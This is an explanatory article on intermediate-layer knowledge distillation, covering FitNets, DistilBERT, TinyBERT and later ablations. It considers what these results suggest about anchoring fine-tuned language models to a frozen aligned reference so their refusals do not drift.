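# Intermediate-layer distillation and its lessons for anchoring language models to an aligned reference

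## What does it mean to match one model's internals to another's?

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, which stays fixed. It usually compares only the two networks' answers. Intermediate-layer distillation also compares the numbers each network computes on the way to its answer, and penalises the student where they differ. Engineers developed both methods to compress models, because a small student that imitates a large teacher well takes up less storage and runs faster.

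The same methods might also help keep a language model aligned during further training. Companies continue to train models after judging them aligned, which here means that the models' values and refusals have passed the companies' tests. The later training can undo part of what they approved. One remedy, called anchoring, is to keep a frozen copy of the approved model, the reference model, and add a penalty that grows as the model in training departs from it. Whether an anchor should act on a model's internals is unsettled. Compression research is the obvious place to look for advice, because it has trained networks to match other networks' internals since 2014.

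### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then adds something to that vector. The running sum is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is that layer's hidden state. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the hidden state h of one token after layer ℓ is

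hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (attention update) + (feed-forward update)

The original transformer used vectors of 512 numbers. BERT-base, the teacher in much of the work on compressing language models, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers.

Attention moves information between tokens. An attention head multiplies every token's hidden state by three learned matrices, which gives each token a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on. A high product means a good match. The head divides the products by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of a key, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The result is an average of the value vectors under those weights:

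Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Each layer runs several heads in parallel and adds their combined result to the residual stream. In a model that generates text, a token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens, while in BERT it uses information from the whole passage.

The feed-forward block then processes each token separately. One matrix expands the token's vector (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original design), a simple non-linear function is applied, and a second matrix returns the result to the original size. The block then adds this result to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the block as a memory in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second supplies what to add when a pattern is present. After the last layer, another matrix converts the hidden state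 into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

These components pass information across layers and positions only through the residual stream, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out formally. Anything a later layer can use from earlier computation must therefore be in the hidden states, so they are natural to compare between models. But the individual numbers in them have no fixed meaning. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Two models that behave identically can thus have very different hidden states.

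### Matching outputs

Output distillation is the simpler method, and its standard form comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). The paper starts from the observation that the probabilities a trained classifier assigns to wrong answers carry information that an ordinary label, such as "car", leaves out. For example, a classifier is unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot, and the ratio of the two probabilities reflects how the network generalises.

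The difficulty is that a confident teacher puts almost all its probability on one answer, so the interesting ratios sit among numbers too small to affect training. Hinton and colleagues divided the logits z by a temperature T before the softmax:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the logits for the BMW are 5 for car, 2 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 95%, 5% and under 1%. At T = 4 they are 57%, 27% and 16%. The order is the same, but the smaller probabilities are now large enough to influence training. The student trains at the same high temperature and uses T = 1 afterwards.

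The usual measure of the remaining gap is the KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities p to the student's q:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal, and it grows fastest where the student gives little probability to outcomes to which the teacher gives high probability. It is not symmetric, so swapping p and q gives a different penalty. Hinton and colleagues minimised cross-entropy instead, which exceeds the KL divergence by an amount that depends only on the teacher, so with a fixed teacher the two train the student identically. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) gives the now common recipe, a weighted sum of the KL divergence and the ordinary loss on the true labels. For a language model, the same calculation runs at every token position, over the whole vocabulary.

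On the MNIST set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one trained only on labels, without regularisation, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities, it made 74.

In a second MNIST experiment, which matters more for anchoring, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images on which the student copied the teacher. The student then made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its bias term for 3 was too low. After they corrected that one number, it made 109 errors, only 14 of them on threes. By copying the teacher, the student had learned to recognize a digit it had never seen, presumably because the teacher's outputs for other digits always included a probability for 3.

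A student that matches its teacher on some inputs won't necessarily match it on others. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (Papamakarios, 2015) treats distillation as minimising the average mismatch over a distribution of inputs, and stresses that the choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of loss. Training directly pushes the student to agree with the teacher only on inputs to which that distribution gives weight. A penalty computed on cookery questions therefore affects a model's answers about weapons only indirectly, if at all.

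### Matching internals

Intermediate-layer matching adds a comparison inside the network. Most versions fit one formula:

total loss = task loss + λ · Σ D( P(student activation), teacher activation )

At each training step, the teacher and student process the same input. The training code records activations at chosen layers of each network, measures the distance D between the activations of each pair of layers, and adds up the distances. It then updates the student but not the teacher. The layer mapping determines which layers are paired. For instance, a student half as deep as the teacher can be matched to every second teacher layer. The projector P is a small trainable map that converts the student's vectors to the teacher's size or coordinates. It can be left out when the vectors are directly comparable.

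*MiniLM* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2020) gives an equally general version, in which the features compared may be output probabilities, hidden states or attention weights, and D is most often the mean squared error or the KL divergence. Output distillation is the special case in which the feature is the final prediction.

The number λ sets how much weight training gives to matching the teacher relative to the student's own task. At zero the student trains normally. As λ grows, the student stays closer to the teacher and has less freedom to fit its task. Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, the first paper to train a student on a teacher's middle layer, warned that such a constraint can be too tight. That is a tuning problem in compression, but it is nearly the whole problem in anchoring, because the point of further training is to change the model.

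### The anchoring problem

Fine-tuning an aligned model means training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, usually with a loss that depends only on those examples. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes the case where the data contain no dangerous content and no refusals. The loss then doesn't reward the model for keeping its old refusals, so whether they survive depends on side effects of the training.

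Fine-tuning on harmless data often makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on harmless data from up to five domains and measured their refusal rates, averaged over seven benchmarks. Of the 16 resulting models, 15 refused less than before. Refusal rates fell by at most 5.6 percentage points after training on mathematics data and by 26 to 44 points after training on general instruction data. With programming data, the rate fell by 0.3 points for Qwen3-4B and by 64.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B, from 78.1% to 13.6%. Each result comes from a single run, and rates varied between benchmarks, with one medically tuned model refusing 79.5% of the requests in one benchmark and 22.1% in another, but the overall decline is hard to dispute.

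Fine-tuning can change more than a model's refusals. In *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), programming data raised a model's score for stereotype bias, and medical data lowered its truthfulness score under every baseline method of selecting examples. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, report that commonsense reasoning also got worse. Drift can occur even when fine-tuning improves the model at its training task. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) reports a model that got better at summarising news, the task it was training on, while its measured safety in Korean got worse.

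An anchor can act on a model's weights, outputs or internals. Penalising change in the weights takes the least compute, since it needs no extra inputs, but Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) warned in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* that distance in weights may be a poor proxy for change in a network's behaviour. *Lost in Refusal* gives an exploratory example. Fine-tuning raised its Korean measure of unsafe behaviour by 14.1 points. Of two random weight changes that matched the fine-tuning change in size in every module, one raised the measure by 0.3 points and the other lowered it by 0.3, and neither effect was distinguishable from zero. A penalty based only on the size of the weight change would have been the same for all three.

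Output matching directly penalises differences in behaviour, usually through the KL divergence from the reference model's predictions. It can also be applied selectively. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) holds the model to the reference's confidence on safety-related tokens and leaves the rest largely unconstrained. The weakness of output matching is that two models can give the same answer for different reasons. A model might refuse every request in the anchoring set because it recognises harm or because it has picked up on a phrase those requests share, and its output probabilities on that set could be identical in both cases.

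Matching internals seems to be a compromise between matching outputs and matching weights. Hidden states carry information about how a model reaches an answer, so a penalty on them might separate the two refusing models where output matching cannot. It also leaves the weights freer than a weight penalty does, because many different weight settings produce nearly the same activations on a given set of inputs. Some evidence suggests that the relevant changes are visible in the hidden states. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tracked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it trained on ten harmful examples. The internal directions associated with refusal shifted and responded less strongly to harmful requests, while attacks succeeded more often. This is a correlation from a deliberately harmful fine-tune, and it does not establish that holding those directions fixed would have preserved the refusals.

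The middle path is therefore a contested hypothesis. In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a loss of exactly the form given above, with D measured on harmful prompts against the aligned model's activations, but they argue that it also needs a constraint on the weights. An internal anchor also shares the limitation Papamakarios identified, since it is computed only on the inputs its designers chose. It may also prevent many changes that the new task requires and that have nothing to do with alignment.

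### What the compression studies measured

Compression research can show which layers, features and distance measures let a student model recover its teacher's ability, but it can't directly show which of them preserve values or refusals, because its experiments measured task accuracy and never alignment. Hinton and colleagues counted errors on digit and speech recognition, Romero and colleagues reported accuracy on image benchmarks, and the language studies tested sentence understanding and question answering. A student could do well on all of these tests and still comply with requests its teacher would refuse.

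Many of the language results come from GLUE (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark that averages scores on nine English sentence-understanding tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another. In one of these tasks, CoLA, the model judges whether sentences are acceptable English. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman collected its 10,657 sentences from linguistics publications for *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018). CoLA is scored by Matthews correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing, and distillation papers usually multiply it by 100. On a sample of 200 sentences, the majority vote of five linguistics PhD students scored 0.713, or 71.3 on that scale.

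## What did the first hint-trained networks gain from a teacher's middle layer?

By 2014 researchers had good evidence that deeper networks learn more useful features, but deep networks were hard to train. Earlier compression work had mostly produced students no deeper than their teachers. Romero and colleagues wanted a student that was deeper than its teacher but much thinner, with each layer computing fewer numbers. Output distillation stopped working once such a student became deep enough, so they gave their students, which they called FitNets, a second target partway up the network.

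The first hint-trained networks were convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image and outputs a stack of grids, called channels, each recording where one pattern appears.

### Training in two stages

A hint is the output of one of the teacher's hidden layers, and the guided layer is the student layer that learns to predict it. Romero and colleagues chose both from around the middle of their networks. In the main experiment, the teacher had 3 convolutional layers and the student had 17, and the student's 11th layer learned to predict the output of the teacher's 2nd.

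The student's layer is usually narrower than the teacher's and, as Papamakarios notes, typically learns different representations. FitNets therefore need a projector, which Romero and colleagues call a regressor. The hint loss for an image x is

L_hint = ½ ‖ u(x) − r(v(x)) ‖²

where u(x) is the teacher's activations at the hint layer, v(x) is the student's activations at the guided layer, and r is the regressor. Training then runs as follows:

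1. Take a trained teacher and a student with small random weights, and attach the regressor to the guided layer.
2. In stage one, train the regressor and the student's layers up to the guided layer to minimise L_hint. The student's later layers don't change, and the labels play no part.
3. In stage two, drop the regressor and the hint loss, and train the whole student on outputs and labels, starting from the weights that stage one found.

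Stage two uses the ordinary output-distillation loss at a temperature of 3, with a weight λ on matching the teacher's outputs. In the main experiments λ fell steadily from 4 to 1 over 500 passes through the data, so even the output matching weakened.

The regressor has to be small. If both layers output 8 × 8 grids, with 192 channels in the teacher and 80 in the student, a regressor that connected every input to every output would need about 63 million weights, several times as many as the teacher itself. Romero and colleagues used a convolutional regressor, which applies the same weights at every position and would need about 15,000 in this example. *Survey on Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2024) still gives this basic design, a projector followed by a squared error, as the general form of the loss.

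A low hint loss means only that the regressor can predict the teacher's activations from the student's, and the two sets of activations may still be very different. This is harmless in compression, but it could be a problem in anchoring. A projector that kept training alongside the model might adapt to the model's drift, and the penalty would then fail to measure some of that drift. A model that starts as a copy of its reference needs no projector, so it avoids the problem.

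### How much the hints added

In the best-known FitNets result, a student with about 2.5 million parameters reached 91.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Its teacher, with about 9 million parameters, reached 90.18%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the student scored 64.96% and the teacher 63.54%. A student with only 250,000 parameters scored 89.01% on CIFAR-10 and ran 13 times faster than the teacher.

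Even where a student beat its teacher, these comparisons can't show what the hint contributed, because the students were also deeper than their teachers and learned from outputs and labels as well. Romero and colleagues isolated the hint's effect by training the same student with and without stage one, on MNIST digits and on classifying small image patches by whether they showed a face.

| Error rate | Teacher | Student, output distillation only | Student, hints first |
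|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.55% | 0.65% | 0.51% |
| Faces, thinnest student | 4.21% | 4.58% | 2.55% |
| Faces, larger student | 4.21% | 1.95% | 1.85% |

The MNIST student made 190 errors on the 10,000 test images (1.9%) when it trained on labels alone. Output distillation cut that to 65, and hints removed another 14, leaving 51, so most of the improvement came from matching outputs. The hint mattered far more for the thinnest face classifier, which used 15 times fewer multiplications than its teacher. It made almost no difference for the larger one, which used 2.5 times fewer.

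Another experiment suggests why. Romero and colleagues fixed the computing budget at 30 million multiplications per image and made the student deeper and thinner within it. With labels alone, they couldn't train networks of more than 5 layers. Output distillation raised the limit to 7 layers, and hints raised it to 13. Hints helped only modestly when a network could be trained without them. With a larger computing budget, they raised a 7-layer network's accuracy from 89.45% to 90.1%.

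### A better starting point

Romero and colleagues attribute the gain to where training begins. Stage two is the same procedure with or without stage one, so a hint can affect the final student only through stage two's starting weights. Deep networks have many regions where the loss is nearly flat or where training settles on a poor solution. Random weights may start a student near one of these regions, and in the researchers' account, the hint gives it a better starting point.

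If that is right, another way of choosing good initial weights should work too, without a teacher. Mishkin and Matas (2015), in *All you need is a good init*, tested this on the same student architectures. They reasoned that if each layer multiplies the size of its input by k, then L layers multiply it by k^L. With k = 0.5 and 17 layers, the signal shrinks by a factor of about 130,000, and the early layers learn almost nothing. Romero and colleagues had drawn all their CIFAR weights from the same narrow range, −0.005 to 0.005. Mishkin and Matas instead gave each layer a random matrix with perpendicular, unit-length rows or columns, then rescaled it until the variance of the layer's output was one.

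With this initialisation, the 2.5-million-parameter FitNet scored 93.94% on CIFAR-10, against 91.61% with hints, and 70.04% on CIFAR-100, against 64.96%. Part of the gain may come from the data, because Mishkin and Matas trained on shifted as well as mirrored images, while the original FitNets saw only mirrored ones. On MNIST, where neither team altered the images, the error rates were 0.48% and 0.51%, a difference of three errors in 10,000. Still, the FitNet could do at least as well without a teacher, even though it had supposedly needed a teacher's middle layer.

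Changing the architecture also worked. *Training Very Deep Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015) rebuilt the FitNets as highway networks, in which each layer has a trainable gate that can pass its input through unchanged. The rebuilt version of the main CIFAR-10 student trained in a single stage, without hints, and averaged 92.28% accuracy over five runs.

Hints were one way to overcome poor starting weights, and other methods soon replaced them. Fine-tuning a language model starts from weights that already work, so the benefit that FitNets demonstrated most clearly has no obvious counterpart in anchoring.

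But the effects of early matching can last. In *Training the Untrainable*, Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024) trained a 50-layer network without convolutions to classify images while matching the layers of a convolutional network. Networks of this design normally overfit images immediately, but this one did not, even though they removed the matching loss after 150 steps. Oddly, the teacher didn't need to be trained. With matching left on throughout, the student's top five guesses included the right answer for 13.1% of ImageNet photographs when it imitated an untrained network, 7.5% when it imitated a trained one and 1.65% when it imitated none. These accuracies are too low to be useful, but they suggest that matching a teacher's layers can help without transferring what the teacher has learned.

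These results don't show whether a student stays similar to its teacher once the matching stops. Romero and colleagues did not report how far the guided layer had moved from the hint by the end of stage two, and they had no reason to, since they wanted an accurate classifier. FitNets is evidence that a teacher's internals can guide the start of training, but it did not test guidance that lasts throughout training, which an anchor has to provide.

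### Keeping the hint on

In FitNets, Romero and colleagues report that their CIFAR-10 student failed to learn when they trained its middle and output layers jointly. The hints in those runs were class labels, which the middle layer had to predict, so the runs did not test joint training on the teacher's middle-layer activations. They trained the output on labels in one run and with distillation in another, and both failed. Two staged versions, which trained the first half of the network to classify before training the whole network, also failed. The network did learn when they placed labels at every hidden layer, but it reached only 88.2% accuracy.

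They attribute the failures to class labels being too demanding a target for a middle layer. A middle layer trained to classify the object directly may discard information that later layers could have used, whereas a teacher's middle layer still holds much of it. That seems plausible, and it means the failures came from the choice of target, so they don't show whether a student can train on its task while matching a teacher's activations.

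In *Paying More Attention to Attention*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) added FitNets-style hints to the task loss on newer networks. Training converged much faster, but the final error on CIFAR-10 fell by only 0.07 to 0.33 percentage points across four teacher–student pairs, while output distillation lowered it by 0.23 to 1.36 points on the same pairs. Zagoruyko and Komodakis also reduced the weight of the hint during training because that gave better results. *Preview-based Category Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Distillation* (2024) later compiled CIFAR-100 results for six pairs, in which students that used hints instead of output matching scored 0.5 to 4.2 points lower.

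*Heterogeneous Knowledge Distillation using Information Flow Modeling* (2020) deliberately fades out intermediate-layer matching. It gives the matching a high weight in the first few passes through the data, when a network's later behaviour is easiest to influence, and then reduces the weight to zero.

The best evidence on why a lasting penalty can hurt comes from image generators. In *REPA Works Until It Doesn't*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to generate images by removing noise, while matching its middle layers to those of a frozen network that recognises images but can't generate them. They scored the results by FID, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. After 100 passes through the data, the generator scored 14.8 without matching, 8.1 with features and attention matched throughout, and 5.3 when they stopped matching halfway.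 In a separate test that matched only features, stopping too early made the results worse.

They also compared the direction in which each loss would change the weights. For the late steps of image generation, which add fine detail, the two directions agreed somewhat at first, became unrelated after about 200,000 training steps, and were opposed after about 400,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the conflict to the teacher, which discards the fine detail that a generator has to learn. The best layer for the penalty may also change during training. In similar generators, *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong* (2026) found that moving the penalty to earlier layers as training progressed worked better than keeping it at one layer, and that the reverse schedule did significantly worse.

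Unlike an image recogniser, an aligned reference model has the same architecture and basic task as the model it anchors. But its penalty can also come to oppose the task loss. In compression, where the teacher is only a means to a more accurate student, that opposition is a reason to drop the penalty. This advice may be exactly wrong when the aim is to stop fine-tuning from removing something, because the opposition may be a sign that the penalty is preventing the removal.

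### How much a middle-layer hint constrains

Romero and colleagues describe the hint as a form of regularisation, a restriction on what the student can learn that may improve its results on new data or prevent it from fitting the task. Guiding a deeper layer restricts more of the network and leaves the student less freedom, so they chose a middle layer. They present this as a design argument and do not report an experiment that varied the depth.

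Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, did vary it, and they measured something closer to an anchor's purpose. They trained an ImageNet classifier on randomly recoloured photographs, so that its answers depended little on colour, and then distilled it into students that never saw a recoloured image. The teacher gave the same answer to a photograph and its recoloured version 92.5% of the time. A student trained without a teacher did so 71.3% of the time, and a student trained to match the teacher's outputs did so 82.1% of the time. The gain shrank considerably when the teacher had not trained on recoloured images, so the students had picked up a property of this particular teacher that their training did not explicitly target.

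Keeping a hint at a middle layer throughout training did little to pass this property on. The student's agreement with the teacher rose steadily as Ojha and colleagues moved the hint deeper, towards the output. They guess that after a middle-layer match, the rest of the student can still work differently from the teacher. If so, the tight constraint that Romero and colleagues avoided helps a student inherit its teacher's behaviour, and an anchor placed only at a middle layer would let the later layers turn the same features into different behaviour.

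## Which losses did DistilBERT and TinyBERT need?

DistilBERT and TinyBERT applied layer matching to language models in 2019, with BERT-base as the teacher. Both papers include ablations, experiments that remove one component of a method to measure its contribution. BERT first learns to predict hidden words in ordinary text (pre-training), then trains on a single task (fine-tuning). DistilBERT learns from its teacher during pre-training, and TinyBERT does so in both steps.

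### DistilBERT's three losses

Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, cut BERT-base from 12 layers to 6 and kept its vectors at 768 numbers. Because the sizes matched, they could start the student from a copy of every second teacher layer instead of from random weights. They then trained it on a weighted sum of three losses:

- the cross-entropy between the teacher's and the student's softened probabilities for each hidden word
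- the ordinary pre-training loss, which rewards the student for predicting the word that actually stood there
- a cosine loss, which pulls the student's hidden states towards the direction of the teacher's

For a student hidden state s and a teacher hidden state t, the usual form of the cosine loss is

L_cos = 1 − (s · t) / (‖s‖ ‖t‖)

DistilBERT's cosine loss is zero when the student's and teacher's vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. It needs no projector because the vectors are the same size and the layers copied from the teacher give the student roughly the teacher's coordinates. Sanh and colleagues do not specify which layers they compared.

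DistilBERT has 40% fewer parameters than BERT-base and scored 77.0 on GLUE, compared with 79.5 for BERT-base. Removing the loss on the teacher's soft outputs lowered DistilBERT's score by 2.96 points, removing the cosine loss lowered it by 1.46, and removing the word-prediction loss lowered it by 0.31. A student trained with all three losses but random starting weights scored 3.69 points lower.

Matching hidden states helped DistilBERT about half as much as matching outputs. Without it, the gap to BERT-base would have grown from 2.5 points to about 4. Word prediction probably added little because the teacher's probabilities usually favour the right word already and also rank the alternatives. Sanh and colleagues don't report how much the ablation results varied across runs, so the 0.31-point drop from removing word prediction may be noise.

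The largest effect came from the starting weights, but a later study found only a small one. In *How to Distill your BERT*, Wang, Weissweiler and colleagues (2023) trained six-layer students on outputs and word prediction. Students that started from random weights averaged 79.3 on seven GLUE tasks, and those that started from the teacher's first six layers averaged 79.6. The randomly initialised student also beat DistilBERT, which averaged 78.5 on the same tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that copying layers matters less when the student trains for long enough.

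### TinyBERT's four losses

Jiao, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *TinyBERT*, wanted a much smaller student, with 4 layers and vectors of 312 numbers. They matched it to BERT-base at every level. Writing S for the student, T for the teacher, MSE for mean squared error and CE for cross-entropy, the losses are

L_embd = MSE(E_S W_e, E_T)

L_hidn = MSE(H_S W_h, H_T)

L_attn = average over heads of MSE(A_S, A_T)

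L_pred = CE(z_T / t, z_S / t)

E holds the vectors that enter the first layer, and H holds one layer's hidden states, with a row for each token. W_e and W_h project vectors from 312 dimensions to 768. A is the matrix of attention scores QKᵀ/√dₖ, and z holds the logits of the final prediction. Jiao and colleagues set the temperature t to 1, so they did not soften the outputs.

The attention loss needs no projector, because the size of A depends only on the number of tokens and both networks have 12 heads per layer. Jiao and colleagues compared the scores before the softmax, because training then converged faster and gave better results. This is stricter than comparing the attention weights, because adding the same number to all of a token's scores changes the squared error but leaves the weights unchanged.

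Each student layer learned from every third teacher layer, a mapping that beat the two alternatives they tried. Training had two stages:

1. In the general stage, the student read English Wikipedia and matched the embeddings, hidden states and attention scores of the original BERT-base. It did not match the outputs.
2. In the task stage, the teacher was a BERT-base already fine-tuned on one GLUE task. The student matched its internals for 10 to 50 passes through the data, depending on the task, and then its outputs for 3 more. Jiao and colleagues enlarged the data by generating up to 20 variants of each example with some words replaced.

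Like FitNets, TinyBERT turned off its layer losses before the student learned to copy the teacher's answers, so it does not test a lasting penalty either. DistilBERT applied all its losses together, but only during pre-training.

The finished TinyBERT student had 13% of its teacher's parameters and scored 2.5 points lower than the teacher on GLUE's test set. It scored 6.8 points higher than a network of the same size that Jiao and colleagues had pre-trained without a teacher.

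### What each TinyBERT loss contributed

The ablation covers three GLUE tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable (CoLA), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI, which has two test sets), and whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC).

| Losses in use | MNLI (two sets) | MRPC | CoLA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.8, 82.9 | 85.8 | 50.8 | 75.6 |
| No embedding loss | 82.3, 82.3 | 85.0 | 46.7 | 74.1 |
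| No output matching | 80.5, 81.0 | 84.3 | 48.2 | 73.5 |
| No hidden-state loss | 81.7, 82.1 | 84.1 | 43.7 | 72.9 |
| No attention loss | 79.9, 80.7 | 82.3 | 41.1 | 71.0 |
| Neither hidden states nor attention | 71.7, 72.3 | 70.1 | 11.2 | 56.3 |

Removing the attention loss lowered the average score most, followed by the hidden-state loss and then output matching. But the order of the last two depends on CoLA, which accounts for about two-thirds of the drop when the hidden-state loss is removed. On MNLI, a far larger dataset, removing output matching lowered the score by about 2 points, and removing the hidden-state loss lowered it by about 1. The student without output matching also lost the enlarged dataset in that step, because it trained on the true labels of the original examples instead of the teacher's probabilities.

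The 56.3 overstates the case for layer matching. The general stage had no output loss, so once Jiao and colleagues removed the hidden-state and attention losses, only the embedding loss remained. That loss acts below the first layer, so none of the student's layers received a training signal, and they entered the task stage with their initial weights. The same small network averaged 63.9 on these tests when it was pre-trained in the ordinary way and fine-tuned without a teacher. A fair comparison would have given the student without layer losses some other form of pre-training.

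Removing both losses lowered the score by 19.3 points, while removing them separately lowered it by only 2.7 and 4.6, because either loss alone was enough to train the layers in the general stage.

Poor pre-training may explain only part of the drop. A student that skipped the general stage but kept layer matching in the task stage averaged 72.5, which suggests that matching on the enlarged task data can make up for much of the general stage's benefit. The comparison is rough because Jiao and colleagues do not specify that student's initial weights.

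Wang and colleagues compared the losses more evenly, using six-layer students that all started from random weights and had the same training budget. Output distillation averaged 79.3, and matching the last layer's hidden states was only 0.4 points better, at 79.7. Matching that layer's attention scores by squared error again did best, at 81.3. Adding the hidden-state loss to the attention loss slightly lowered the average, to 81.1.

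### Can layer matching replace output matching?

In preliminary experiments, Jiao and colleagues found that output matching in the general stage did not further improve results on later tasks when the student was already matching the teacher's embeddings and layers. They report this in a footnote without giving numbers. The finding seems to conflict with DistilBERT, where output matching was the most valuable of the three losses.

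TinyBERT had more internal guidance than DistilBERT. DistilBERT had one loss on the direction of its hidden states, while TinyBERT matched attention scores and complete hidden states at all four layers. TinyBERT also matched outputs later, in the task stage, so the footnote shows at most that a student can do without output matching while it is learning general features.

A student trained to copy its teacher's hidden states, but not to match its outputs, can fail completely. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026) tested such students by measuring perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. With Qwen3-1.7B as the teacher, the student's perplexity was 83,248 even though its training loss had fallen visibly, compared with about 18 for students trained on the teacher's probabilities.

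That is a warning for anchoring, because a low internal loss might be mistaken for evidence that a model still behaves like its reference. An anchored model is much less likely to fail this badly, since it starts with working outputs. But small differences in a hidden state can still matter a lot if they lie in the directions that the output matrix uses, and squared error doesn't give those directions extra weight.

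### Overfitting to the teacher's layers

The best evidence against routine layer matching comes from Ko, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Intermediate Layer Distillation for Compressing Language Models*. They used the bottom six layers of BERT-base as the student and distilled a fine-tuned BERT-base into it on each of eight GLUE tasks. Output distillation averaged 78.9, while TinyBERT's method, which matches the layers first, averaged 76.0.

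TinyBERT's method trailed output distillation most on small datasets. On RTE, an inference task with 2,500 training examples, it scored 57.2 and output distillation scored 65.7. On QQP, which has 364,000 examples, the scores were 90.2 and 90.4. When Ko and colleagues cut every training set to 1,000 examples, TinyBERT's method averaged 64.2 and output distillation 67.8. When they replaced 30% of the labels at random, the averages were 71.4 and 74.1.

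Ko and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting, meaning that the student reproduces the teacher's internals on the training examples in a way that doesn't carry over to new ones. They found that after a student had matched its teacher on RTE, its training loss during fine-tuning fell faster than that of students matched on other tasks, while its loss on unseen examples rose. They also trained simple classifiers on each layer's hidden states. In students matched at every layer, the classifiers on the lower layers fitted the RTE training set unusually well, and those on the higher layers gave worse results.

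Their remedy has three parts. They match only the last layer, they match it on more varied inputs, and they add a penalty that discourages memorisation. For the inputs, they first tried borrowing another task's data. A student that matched its teacher on MNLI's 393,000 examples and then learned RTE scored 70.6 on RTE, against 67.2 for one that did its matching on RTE itself. The final method instead blends pairs of training sentences. If a and b are the embeddings of two sentences, λ is a random number between 0 and 1, and f gives the student's last-layer activations, the extra penalty is the distance between

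f(λa + (1 − λ)b) and λf(a) + (1 − λ)f(b)

The student's response to a blend of training examples should therefore be the same blend of its responses to the individual examples. This discourages sharp changes between training examples, and the blends provide a practically unlimited supply of inputs on which to match the teacher. With the full remedy, the truncated student averaged 80.1 on the complete datasets, 69.7 with 1,000 examples per task and 75.3 with noisy labels. It beat output distillation in all three settings.

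The overfitting also depends on the student. When Ko and colleagues used a six-layer BERT that had its own pre-training, TinyBERT's method beat output distillation on four of the six tasks with both scores available. Jiao and colleagues report 73.4 on RTE for a six-layer TinyBERT, 16 points above the truncated student, but that TinyBERT had been through the general stage and trained on the enlarged data. Without the enlarged data, the four-layer TinyBERT's average fell by 7.2 points, more than it fell without the attention loss. Layer matching seems to work well when there is plenty of text to train on.

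An anchor built from a few hundred harmful requests would have less text than RTE. If the same thing happened there, the model would learn to match the reference model's hidden states on those requests but drift on requests worded differently. This is an extrapolation, because Ko and colleagues measured accuracy on unseen examples, not resemblance to the teacher. It is easy to check by measuring the anchoring loss on held-out prompts.

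They also found that matching the layers first and then the outputs worked slightly better than matching both at once. The RTE scores were 67.2 versus 66.7, or 70.6 versus 68.9 with MNLI as the matching data. An anchor can't use the better schedule because it has to stay on throughout training.

### A good start reduces the benefit

Wang and colleagues also distilled a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, into three-layer students. Some students started from the teacher's layers 4, 8 and 12, and others from its first three. Each student trained first with the internal losses, matching the layers it had started from, and then with output distillation. The averages are over seven GLUE tasks.

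| Loss | Start from layers 4, 8, 12 | Start from layers 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 71.8 | 79.4 |
| Hidden states, then outputs | 75.8 | 78.8 |
| Attention scores, then outputs | 76.5 | 77.6 |

Internal losses added 4 to 5 points when the student started from the worse weights, taken from spaced-out layers, but made it slightly worse when it started from the better ones. Wang and colleagues recommend matching attention because it gave steady results from any starting weights, although the best student in the table used no internal loss. If an ablation had tried only the spaced-out layers, layer matching would have seemed to give an advantage that disappears with better starting weights.

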